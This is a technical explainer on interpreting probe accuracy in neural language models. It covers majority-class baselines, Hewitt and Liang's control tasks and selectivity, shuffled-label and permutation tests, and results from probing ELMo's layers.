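# Control tasks, selectivity and baselines for interpreting probe accuracy

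## Why probe accuracy needs a comparison

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal activations of a neural network. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. High probe accuracy on new text does not by itself show that the network has learned about parts of speech, because several other things can produce the same accuracy. Researchers therefore compare it with the accuracy of the same probe in other conditions, such as on an untrained network or on labels drawn at random.

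Probing is about a decade old. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the name "probes" to classifiers attached to the layers of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers. Like a thermometer, a probe takes a measurement without disturbing what it measures. But a thermometer comes calibrated, while a probe has to learn what to measure from labelled examples, and may simply learn the task itself.

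### Encoders, representations and words

A neural network for text is made up of layers. The input layer turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), and each later layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The network under study is called the encoder, and the vector it produces for a word or text at a given layer is called a representation.

Two encoders, ELMo and BERT, recur in the early experiments. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which combines a language model that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word. Its two main layers are LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running memory. Together with the input layer, they produce three vectors per word. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a network in which each position draws directly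 on all the others. It learns mainly by filling in masked words from the context on both sides. One version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the other has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

A word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in text. "The children play cards during the play" contains two tokens of the type "play", the first a verb and the second a noun. Older word-vector methods store one vector per type, so both tokens get the same vector. ELMo and BERT compute each token's vector from the whole sentence, so the two tokens can get different vectors.

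### One probing experiment

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, is the standard example. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo for parts of speech using the Penn Treebank, a collection of text in which each word has one of 45 tags. They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences.

The experiment begins by freezing ELMo, so that its weights keep the values they had after its own training. The researchers feed in the training sentences and store, for every word token, the vector *h* from the first LSTM layer together with the correct tag. From here on the probe sees only one vector at a time, never the sentence. A linear probe computes

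softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *A* is a table of weights with one row per tag, *b* holds one constant per tag, and the softmax function turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to raise the probability of the correct tags, and no correction flows back into ELMo. At the end the probe tags held-out sentences, and its accuracy is the share of tokens that it tags correctly. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2 percent.

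Many studies use a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in place of the linear probe. It inserts a hidden layer:

softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

where *g* replaces negative numbers by zero (the formula leaves out the constants). The hidden layer lets the probe react to combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot pick out. It also adds a great deal of capacity. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 adjustable weights, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has just over a million. The MLP scored 97.3, a tenth of a point more. Those who prefer linear probes want to find information that is easy to get at; those who prefer MLPs reply that an encoder may store useful properties in a form that no linear function can read.

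Peters and colleagues had earlier run nearly the same experiment with a linear classifier, which reached 97.3 percent accuracy on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.8 percent on its second. They reasoned that the result is a "direct test" of the representations because a linear classifier adds so little capacity of its own. Much of the later work on baselines is about whether a linear classifier's accuracy is such a test.

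### Finding a floor

Whether 97.2 percent is a high score depends on what one compares it with, as Belinkov says of a hypothetical score of 87.8. A natural upper reference is a system built only for the task, and Peters and colleagues listed dedicated taggers at 97.3 to 97.8 percent. The simplest lower reference is the majority-class baseline, which gives every token the most common label.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with the majority-class baseline can reverse the impression given by raw scores. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports both for linear probes on BERT across six properties. The best raw score was 93.53 percent, for named entities, where the probe identifies whether a word is part of the name of a person, place or other entity. Most words belong to no name, so the majority-class baseline is 86.09 percent. On the 45 part-of-speech tags, the probe scored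 89.50 percent against a baseline of 13.22 percent. The probe therefore removed a little over half of the baseline's errors on named entities and about 88 percent of them on tags.

This is still a very low hurdle. The majority-class baseline never looks at the word.

### Rival explanations of a high score

Researchers usually hope to show that the encoder learned the property. For example, they might hope to show that ELMo, in training to predict words, came to separate nouns from verbs because the distinction helped. No experiment tests this directly. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's plain-language companion to the paper with Liang, describes the narrower hypothesis that probing does test, which is that a given family of functions, trained on a given dataset, can use features of the representation to predict the property on held-out examples better than it can with a baseline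 representation. This narrower hypothesis can be true for reasons other than the encoder having learned the property.

The input may already reveal the property. Most English word types nearly always take the same part-of-speech tag, and a table that stores each word's most frequent tag scored 88.6 percent in Zhang and Bowman (2018), *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, with a tenth of the usual labels. A probe that can identify the word can do as well without using anything the encoder learned about grammar. The problem persists in larger models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that in every model examined, a linear probe can read properties of a word's spelling from the word's own position, largely from the input layer, before any context comes in. Probes that flag harmful requests may have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*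 (2025), a probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google, scored 99.6 percent on familiar data and 29.5 percent on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from another source. A drop that large suggests that the probe had learned surface patterns in its training set, so the study compares such probes with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases.

A network's architecture can also make information easier for a probe to extract before any training. An LSTM with random weights still mixes each word's vector with traces of its neighbours, and a probe can use that mixture. In images, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit-recognition network cut a linear probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. In such cases the encoder has learned nothing, and the probe does well because the architecture passes the input along in a convenient form.

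A probe's accuracy can also come from its own learning. Hewitt's companion post illustrates this with a toy language whose words fall into three classes, Q, R and S, and an encoder that emits only two symbols, M and N, which do not separate R from S. If the representation also identifies the word, as real representations usually do, the probe can memorise from its training labels which words are R and which are S. It will then classify all three accurately, although it learned the distinction between R and S from the labels.

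Finally, the result may be noise. On a test set of 1,000 independent words, an accuracy near 97 percent has a standard error of about half a point, the same size as the gap between ELMo's two layers in Peters and colleagues' experiment. Their test set was far larger, so their sampling error was small. But retraining a probe or an encoder with a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, can also change the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore advises researchers to check their findings across seeds and data splits.

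These explanations can all be true at once. If a probe scores 97 percent, most of that accuracy may come from word identity, a little from the encoder's architecture, and the last few points from something the encoder learned.

### The difficulty with representations that lose nothing

Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves its input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn from it any task that is computable from that input. Asking whether the representation contains the information is therefore not enough to interpret a probe's accuracy.

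Suppose an encoder gives every sentence *x* a different representation *h*. Then some function recovers *x* from *h*. Composing that function with a perfect tagger, which maps *x* to tags, gives a function that maps *h* to the right tags every time. This works regardless of what the encoder learned, as long as it lost no information about the sentence. The companion post compares the encoder to a camera. One can train a network to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera learned to classify.

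Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer below, so it can lose information about a label but never add any. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then I(*X*;*Z*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. The raw text therefore holds at least as much information about its parts of speech as any layer of ELMo. Alain and Bengio concluded that a network makes information more convenient to use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the file's raw bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person who needed to recognize the lion quickly could do so only from the photograph.

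Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have proved the argument's premise for one large family of encoders. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they show that decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design of GPT-2 and Llama, almost surely give different prompts different vectors at the last token. For two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw hits with probability zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent does not move the weights into that probability-zero set. In experiments, they compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none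 that shared a vector, and they recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2's activations without error.

The theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones. In these models, information about every property computable from the prompt is therefore present both before and after training, so its presence can't distinguish one property from another or a trained model from an untrained one. This is true even when the probe is restricted to one token's representation, because a single vector is enough to hold the information.

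The theorem does not cover ELMo or BERT, and vectors can differ without being easy to tell apart. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were only 0.001 apart, and a linear probe with a finite training set may be unable to use such a small difference. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of recovering text from GPT-2's hidden states to the computation required, since the hidden states determine the text. Actual probes are limited in size and data, so their accuracy does depend on how accessible a property is. How much of that accessibility comes from the encoder remains open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes between a property that is "computable from" a representation and one that is "encoded in" it, and accuracy alone does not show which of the two applies.

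### The comparisons

Each rival explanation predicts that some simpler arrangement would score about as well, and researchers can build that arrangement and measure it.

| Explanation of a high score | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| One label is very common | Majority-class baseline |
| The input already reveals the property | A predictor that sees only the word; text with its word order shuffled |
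| The architecture passes the input along | The same kind of probe on an untrained encoder |
| The probe learned the mapping from its labels | A control task, which gives each word type one fixed random label |
| The result is noise | Repeated runs with other seeds and data splits |
| The encoder learned the property | The trained encoder's score against all of the above |

Beating one of these baselines rules out only one explanation for a probe's accuracy. For example, BERT's 76-point lead over the majority class on part-of-speech tags does not show that the probe needed more than the identity of the word. Hewitt makes the same point about untrained encoders in his companion post. They show what accuracy was available before training, but they do not directly measure how many decisions the probe can make by itself.

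A probe's accuracy does not show whether the encoder uses the property, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, cautions. A linear probe found the beginnings of phrases in BERT's vectors with 85.12 percent accuracy, against a majority-class baseline of 59.25 percent. When Elazar and colleagues removed that information just before the final prediction step, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00 percent to 94.21 percent.

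## Control tasks with a random label for each word

A control task measures how well a probe can do when it has to learn the labels entirely by itself. Hewitt and Liang build one by keeping the sentences, the representations and the set of possible labels from the real task, and replacing the correct labels with random ones. Each word type gets one label, so every occurrence of "play" has the same label. A probe can score well on held-out text only by recognising words from their vectors and memorising each word's label.

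### Drawing the labels

In Hewitt and Liang's notation, a task is a function that takes a sentence of words *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and returns one output per word, each from a fixed set. For part-of-speech tagging, that set is the 45 tags. To make the control task, the researcher goes through the vocabulary and draws a tag *C*(*v*) at random for each word type *v*, independently of the draws for all other types. Hewitt and Liang call *C*(*v*) the control behaviour of *v*. Every token then takes the label of its type:

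*f*control(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *C*(*x*₁), …, *C*(*x*ₙ)

The same table of labels applies to the training and test sentences. A new probe of the same kind as the real-task probe is trained on the same vectors with these labels, and its accuracy on the test sentences is the control-task accuracy. The probe's selectivity is the real-task accuracy minus the control-task accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label is a deterministic function of its word type, so the probe can learn something that carries over to new sentences. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently at random. ELMo was trained before the labels were drawn, so, as Hewitt argues in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, no representation can have learned the task in advance. A rule such as "words with an even number of letters are nouns"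 would have structure but no randomness, and an encoder that represents word length could help a probe with it.

The draws follow the real distribution of tags. If 13 percent of the tokens in the treebank are singular nouns, each word type has a 13 percent chance of the label "singular noun". On average over draws, 13 percent of the tokens in the control task then carry that label, and a probe that always gives the most common answer does about equally well on both tasks. With uniform draws, that probe would be right only one time in 45 on the control task, and part of the gap between the two accuracies would come from the change in label frequencies. Hewitt and Liang say the exact distribution isn't crucial. The label frequencies in any single table will differ from the average anyway, because a few word types are very common and every occurrence of a type such as "the" gets the same label.

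### A worked example

Take a training set of three sentences: "the children play", "the play ended" and "a dog barked". There are three tags, and each covers three of the nine tokens, so a fair three-way draw matches the real distribution. The test set is "the children barked" and "a cat ended the play". One draw might give this table:

| Word type | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
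| a | determiner | noun |
| children | noun | noun |
| dog | noun | verb |
| play | verb or noun | determiner |
| ended | verb | noun |
| barked | verb | determiner |
| cat (test set only) | noun | determiner |

The control task now labels "The children play" as verb, noun, determiner, and "the play ended" as verb, determiner, noun. "Children" keeps its real tag by chance, as about one word in three will here. "Play" was a verb in the first training sentence and a noun in the second, but the control task labels it a determiner in both. Critics of the method object to this loss of ambiguity, among other things.

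A probe that has memorised the table gets seven of the eight test tokens right. The eighth, "cat", never occurred in training. On the real task, a probe can still infer that "cat" is a noun, because the word follows "a" and the encoder's vector for it probably resembles the one for "dog". On the control task, the resemblance to "dog" suggests the label "verb", which is wrong here, and in general such an inference would be right no more often than a guess.

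### The highest possible score

Hewitt and Liang note that control-task accuracy can be at most the share *s* of test tokens whose type occurs in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. The most common label has probability *c*.

For a word type that occurs in training, the training labels reveal *C*(*v*), so a probe that recognises the word and remembers its label can be right every time. For a type that does not occur in training, the draw of *C*(*v*) is independent of everything available to the probe, including the word's vector. If the probe answers with label *y*, it is right with the probability of *y*, which is at most *c*. Hence

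ceiling = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

In the example this is 7/8 + 1/8 × 1/3, or 91.7 percent. That figure is an average over draws of the table, since with any one table the guess for "cat" is either right or wrong.

A lookup table reaches the highest possible accuracy on a control task without any training. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a table that returns the label each word had in the training set, or the most frequent label if the word is unknown. A probe receives a vector instead of a word, so it must also identify the word from the vector. Its control-task accuracy therefore depends both on its capacity and on how easily word identity can be read from the representation. Hewitt and Liang's MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.8 percent on the tagging control, so it had memorised the labels for most of the common vocabulary.

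The ceiling also depends on how the researcher splits the data. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word. No word in their test set occurs in the training set, and they left out control tasks because, they argued, this split already prevents memorisation. In the formula, *s* is then zero and the ceiling falls to *c*. Every probe would score at chance on a control task with one label per word, so the task could not distinguish between probes. But the split has to separate the units whose vectors the probe reads. In part of their study, the probe reads the vector of a word's last token, one of the fragments into which these models cut words. Two different words can end in the same fragment, so a split by words can leave some fragments in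 both sets. For their probes on single fragments, Datta and colleagues made sure that no fragment occurred in both.

### Dependency edges

Tagging is an easy case because the possible labels are the same for every sentence. Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. In "the children play", the parent of "the" is "children" and the parent of "children" is "play". The probe outputs the parent's position in the sentence, so longer sentences have more possible outputs. A table that always assigned "position 9" to a word would not work for a five-word sentence, which has no such position.

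They therefore randomly assign each word type one of three behaviours, with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. All three work for sentences of any length. Suppose "the" is assigned "last", "children" is assigned "itself" and "barked" is assigned "first". Then the outputs for "the children barked" are 3, 2 and 1. These edges don't form a tree, but they don't need to, because the real task also scores each edge separately. The probe receives the vectors of the whole sentence along with the word's own vector, so it can locate the first and last words.

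The control task for parsing resembles the real task less closely than the one for tagging does. No word in a real parse is its own parent, and most parents are neither the first nor the last word. Guessing is also more accurate than in the tagging control. A guess for an unknown word is right at least a third of the time, and can be right two thirds of the time if the word comes first in the sentence, because "itself" and "first" are the same position there.

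### Shuffled labels

Many studies permute the labels across individual examples instead of fixing one label per word type, so two tokens of "the" can have different labels. This control sounds similar but behaves quite differently, because held-out accuracy is at chance however powerful the probe is. As with the unknown words above, the training data contains no information about the label of any test example, so a prediction is right only as often as the predicted label is common. Shuffling amounts to a control task in which every token is its own word type, with *s* equal to zero.

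Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how far test accuracy can fall below training accuracy when labels are random. They assigned a random class to each image in CIFAR10, a dataset with ten classes, and trained standard image networks on the result. Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, fitted 100 percent of the random training labels but scored 9.78 percent on the test set, where guessing gives 10 percent. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 85.75 percent on the test set. An MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units and 1.2 million parameters, roughly the size of Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe, fitted 99.34 percent of the random labels and scored 10.61 percent on the test set.

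Training accuracy on random labels measures capacity. Zhang and colleagues connect it to Rademacher complexity, a quantity from learning theory that measures how closely a family of functions can fit random labels on a given set of inputs, averaged over the possible labellings. Test accuracy on the same labels does not measure capacity. Hewitt and Liang discuss this experiment and say their control tasks differ from it in the level at which labels are randomized. They assign a random label to each word type, which leaves a strong pattern for the probe to find, while labels drawn for each example leave none.

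*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) also reports near-chance accuracy on shuffled labels, using probes on 13 language models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. In a three-way task, the probes scored between 0.326 and 0.341 on shuffled labels and between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real ones. The study treats the drop as evidence that the classifier is not just separating arbitrary classes, but a probe that could separate any classes in its training data would also have scored about a third on new examples with shuffled labels.

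The chance level can be higher than one over the number of labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies encoders that process sequences step by step. Its control shuffles whole sequences of labels, so each label keeps its position but moves to a different sequence. Some labels are more common at some positions than at others, so a probe can beat uniform guessing by using position alone. For a task based on the six ways to order three objects, a baseline that uses only position scores 17.71 percent, compared with 16.67 percent for uniform guessing. The control probes scored between 17.47 and 17.88 percent.

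Shuffling is still useful for finding mistakes. If a probe beats chance on shuffled labels by more than sampling noise, information about the test labels must have leaked into it. Suppose a researcher picks the 20 neurons that best fit the labels of the entire dataset, including the test examples, and then trains a probe on those neurons. If the researcher repeats both steps with shuffled labels, accuracy will be above chance because the selection used the test labels.

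Several studies cite Hewitt and Liang, or use their terms, for controls that shuffle labels. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) cites them for shuffling labels across texts, and defines selectivity as the difference between real and control accuracy divided by control accuracy. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) cites them for permuting the training labels. Scores computed with these controls have a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. When control accuracy is at chance for every probe, subtracting it (or dividing by it) ranks the probes exactly as their raw accuracy does, so the score doesn't penalise an MLP for memorising the vocabulary.

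### Shuffling as a test of association

Shuffled labels do answer a statistical question, which is whether the representation and the label are related at all. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as testing whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data, and note its wide use in computational biology. The researcher scores the probe on the real labels, then permutes the labels, retrains the probe and scores it again, and repeats this *m* times. If *k* of the permuted scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

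*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

The Python library scikit-learn uses this formula in its *permutation_test_score* function. In the documentation's example, a classifier scores 0.810 on the real labels and an average of 0.505 over 100 permutations, with a standard deviation of 0.057. None of the permutations scores as high as 0.810, so *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 permutations, the lowest possible *p* would be 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

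The test is worth running when data are scarce. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied it to probes on networks trained on recordings of brain activity. A probe that distinguished patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people scored 0.836, against an average of 0.503 for permuted labels (*p* = 0.0099). A comparison of Alzheimer's disease with frontotemporal dementia gave 0.670, but this was not clearly above chance, because the permuted scores averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106 (*p* = 0.099).

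A small p-value rejects only the hypothesis that representation and label are independent. This is a very weak conclusion for parts of speech, because word types and tags are strongly related. An encoder that gave each word type an arbitrary vector and ignored the sentence would pass the test easily. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly describes its shuffled labels as a check on the association between label and representation, and adds a separate classifier that sees only short strings of characters from the text.

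What the test can detect depends on the unit that the researcher shuffles. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, worked this out for medical data two years before Hewitt and Liang's paper. When each patient contributes many recordings and some land in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier can recognise the patient and recall the diagnosis. They simulated 20 subjects, 13 ill and 7 healthy, whose data contained no trace of the disease. The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.80. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random ill case above a random healthy one, so chance is 0.5.)

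They then shuffled the diagnoses between subjects, so that each subject kept a single label across all recordings. The median AUC on the shuffled labels was 0.77, and about 30 percent of the shuffles did at least as well as the real labels, so recognising subjects accounted for the whole result. If they had shuffled the labels between individual recordings, the AUCs would have centred on 0.5, and even 0.77 would have looked significant, with a p-value of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸. When they put all of a subject's recordings on the same side of the split, the AUC on the real labels fell to 0.57 and the shuffled scores centred on 0.5. A control task applies the same procedure to words, giving each word a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs.

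### Choosing the unit for other inputs

A researcher can adapt the method to another kind of input by identifying a feature the probe could recognise and memorise, then assigning one fixed random label to each value of that feature. For tagging, the feature is the word type. It may be the position in the sequence if the model's answers depend heavily on position, or the prompt template if the dataset was built from a handful of templates.

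When a task concerns two words at once, the natural unit to label is the pair. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to name the smallest phrase that contains two given words, and for the control they gave each pair of word types a fixed random label. They point out that this control is harder because there are more pairs than words. For BERT, their figures imply a control accuracy of 22.4 percent for pairs, against 78.5 percent for a simpler task with one label per word. Part of the gap comes from the number of labels (28 phrase types against a few position markers), and part from the many test pairs that never occur in training. A selectivity of 60 points on one task and 15 on another therefore does not show that the encoder's representations contain more information about the first.

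If a word can carry several labels at once, the table of random labels needs an entry for each of them. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) gives every word type a random list of grammatical features. Each feature is drawn at its frequency in the training data, so a feature found on 4 of every 100 tokens has a 4 percent chance of appearing in any word's list.

For some inputs, it is not obvious which unit should get a random label. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for tagging in six African languages but not for recognising names, because a name can span several words and it is unclear what should carry the label. They judged control tasks inapplicable to classifying news articles by topic. For both name recognition and topic classification, they compared against untrained networks instead.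 An article hardly ever appears in both the training and the test set, so *s* in the formula for the ceiling is near zero, and giving each article a random label is the same as shuffling labels. A control task needs a unit that recurs, such as the newspaper an article came from.

A control task can also have too few units. With two templates and two labels, half of all draws give both templates the same label, which the probe can predict without looking at the input. Such chance imbalances average out over a vocabulary of thousands of words, but with only a handful of templates or sources, the researcher has to repeat the draw many times and report the spread of the results.

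## Selectivity and what it showed about ELMo probes

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a linear probe that tags 97.2 percent of words correctly and gets 71.2 percent of the random labels right has a selectivity of 26.0 points. Hewitt and Liang proposed the measure in November 2019 as a guide to choosing probes and comparing representations. On ELMo, they found that a standard MLP was far less selective than a linear probe with nearly the same accuracy. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate at tagging but less selective than probes on its second layer.

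### The argument for selectivity

The argument has four steps:

1. The encoder cannot have learned the control labels, which came after its training.
2. A probe that predicts these labels on new text must have memorised them, word type by word type, from its own training data.
3. Real tags also depend heavily on the word type, so a probe that can memorise labels for words could score well on the real task in the same way.
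4. High accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about the encoder if the same kind of probe also does well on the control task.

Control-task accuracy also depends on the representation. It fell substantially for all three probing methods in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) when a random encoder replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang rely on this dependence when they compare ELMo's layers.

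Aduah and Meyer give the example of a probe that outputs "verb" whenever the word is "walk", with no information about the word's role in the sentence. But the argument shows only that a probe could have worked from memory, because researchers train the real-task probe and the control probe separately, and the real-task probe may learn an easier rule than memorising the vocabulary.

Selectivity also does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the encoder, although Aduah and Meyer describe it as isolating the contribution of the model's linguistic knowledge. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment and included ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context. An MLP on that layer scored 93.7 percent on the real tags and 96.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of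 −3.1. The control score is higher because the control label depends only on the word type, while the real tag of a word such as "play" also depends on context. Selectivity is negative here even though the input layer clearly helps a great deal with tagging. Likewise, a selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 of the probe's 97.2 points came from ELMo's training.

### Linear probes and MLPs on the first layer

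Hewitt and Liang ran their main comparison on ELMo's first LSTM layer, which earlier work had found the most useful across a wide range of tasks. They trained the probes on the Penn Treebank and measured accuracy on its development set of about 40,000 words. By default, their MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer and no restrictions such as dropout.

For dependency edges, a bilinear probe gives word *j* the following score as a candidate parent of word *i*:

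*h*ⱼᵀ*A* *h*ᵢ

Here *A* is a square matrix of learned weights, and a softmax turns the scores of all the candidates into probabilities. The MLP instead concatenates the two vectors and passes the result through one or two hidden layers to get the score.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
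| | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, the one-layer MLP is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe, which means it labels about 40 more words correctly in the development set. On the control task, it is 21.6 points more accurate, a difference of nearly 8,700 words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's greater capacity may explain its small gain in tagging accuracy.

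The dependency results are harder to interpret. The one-layer MLP beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task, but scores slightly higher still on random labels. Memorising word types should help less here than in tagging, because a word's type says little about its parent's position in the sentence. A high control score is therefore weaker evidence that memorisation explains the real-task score. Hewitt and Liang take the MLPs' lead as a sign that ELMo holds some information about syntactic trees that a bilinear function cannot extract.

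Even the linear probe learned the random labels for most of the text. If each word type always had the same vector of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe could fit arbitrary labels to any 1,024 types whose vectors are linearly independent, by solving for weights that produce the right scores. The thousand most common words make up well over half of ordinary English text, so fitting their labels would cover most of it. ELMo vectors vary with context, so this is only a rough guide to what a linear probe can memorise.

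Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part-of-speech tagging and examined their mistakes. The MLPs had their largest advantage in distinguishing nouns from adjectives, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank tags "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes were better at singular proper nouns. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLPs often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, but the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that an MLP can detect a plural ending and membership in a name separately, then combine them into a distinction of its own. If so, a less selective probe would reflect the encoder less faithfully, but they did not test this explanation.

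### Restricting the probe

Researchers often restrict a flexible probe to narrow the gap between its training and test accuracy. This may not stop the probe from memorising word types, because the labels it memorises are just as correct in the test data. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested how five kinds of restriction affect selectivity.

| Restriction | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rank for linear and bilinear probes, fewer hidden units for MLPs | 2 to 45 for tagging, 5 to 100 for dependencies | Higher selectivity at little cost in accuracy |
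| Fewer training sentences | 4,000 or 400 | Higher selectivity on tagging, but much lower accuracy on dependencies |
| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | 0.01 to 10 | Higher selectivity, especially on dependencies, but only at some settings |
| Dropout, which sets random inputs and hidden units to zero during training | 20 to 80 percent | Higher selectivity for bilinear probes, no consistent gain for MLPs |
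| Early stopping | 1,500 to 50,000 training steps | Little change on tagging, higher selectivity for MLPs on dependencies |

Dropout was the most popular of these methods at the time. At 40 percent, it lowered the one-layer MLP's selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 4.1 and the two-layer MLP's from 4.2 to 3.4. It worked better on the simpler probes, raising the linear probe from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's running text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe without dropout, which contradicts its own table.)

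The reason for reducing the number of training sentences is that a probe should need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary. The tagging results are consistent with this.

Limiting the size of the hidden layer raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang's table caption gives this MLP 10 hidden units, but their text gives 45. The larger number fits better with Voita and Titov's replication, in which an MLP with 50 units scored 82.0 percent on the control task, close to Hewitt and Liang's 80.6 percent. Either way, most of the usual 1,000 units were unnecessary for tagging.

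A linear probe of rank 10 reached the highest selectivity on tagging, 33.0, with 97.0 percent accuracy on the real task and 64.0 percent on the control. It first compresses each vector to 10 numbers. This still leaves plenty of room for memorising, since even two numbers are enough to separate 45 labels, which can sit at different points on a circle.

Voita and Titov tried five sizes of one-layer MLP on both of ELMo's LSTM layers and measured accuracy on the test set:

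| Hidden units | Layer 1: real / control | Layer 1: selectivity | Layer 2: real / control | Layer 2: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 / 92.7 | 5.0 | 97.0 / 86.7 | 10.3 |
| 500 | 97.5 / 91.6 | 5.9 | 97.0 / 86.3 | 10.7 |
| 250 | 97.5 / 89.9 | 7.6 | 97.1 / 84.2 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 97.6 / 86.4 | 11.2 | 97.1 / 80.0 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 97.6 / 82.0 | 15.6 | 97.2 / 75.0 | 22.2 |

Selectivity triples on the first layer and doubles on the second, while accuracy on the real task changes by at most 0.2 points. A selectivity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the probe, and scores from different studies can be compared only if the studies used similar probes.

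Restricting the MLPs reduced accuracy more on dependency edges. With weight decay, the one-layer MLP's selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2, but its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5 percent. A bilinear probe with weight decay did better on both, with 91.0 percent accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9. A smaller two-layer MLP kept an accuracy of 92.8 percent, but its selectivity was only 3.0. Hewitt and Liang write that their chosen settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases, but the bilinear probe had a higher selectivity with dropout, 16.7 at 90.4 percent accuracy.

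Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective overall. Researchers also don't need to search for special settings when using these probes. Hewitt and Liang still allow for MLPs where a property may be encoded nonlinearly, provided that researchers tune the MLPs for selectivity. Datta and colleagues still cited the finding about linear probes in 2026 to support using a single linear layer.

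### Comparing ELMo's layers

Peters and colleagues had found ELMo's first LSTM layer better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same ranking, with 97.2 percent accuracy on the first layer and 96.6 percent on the second. One explanation is that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Another is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and guess the tag from it.

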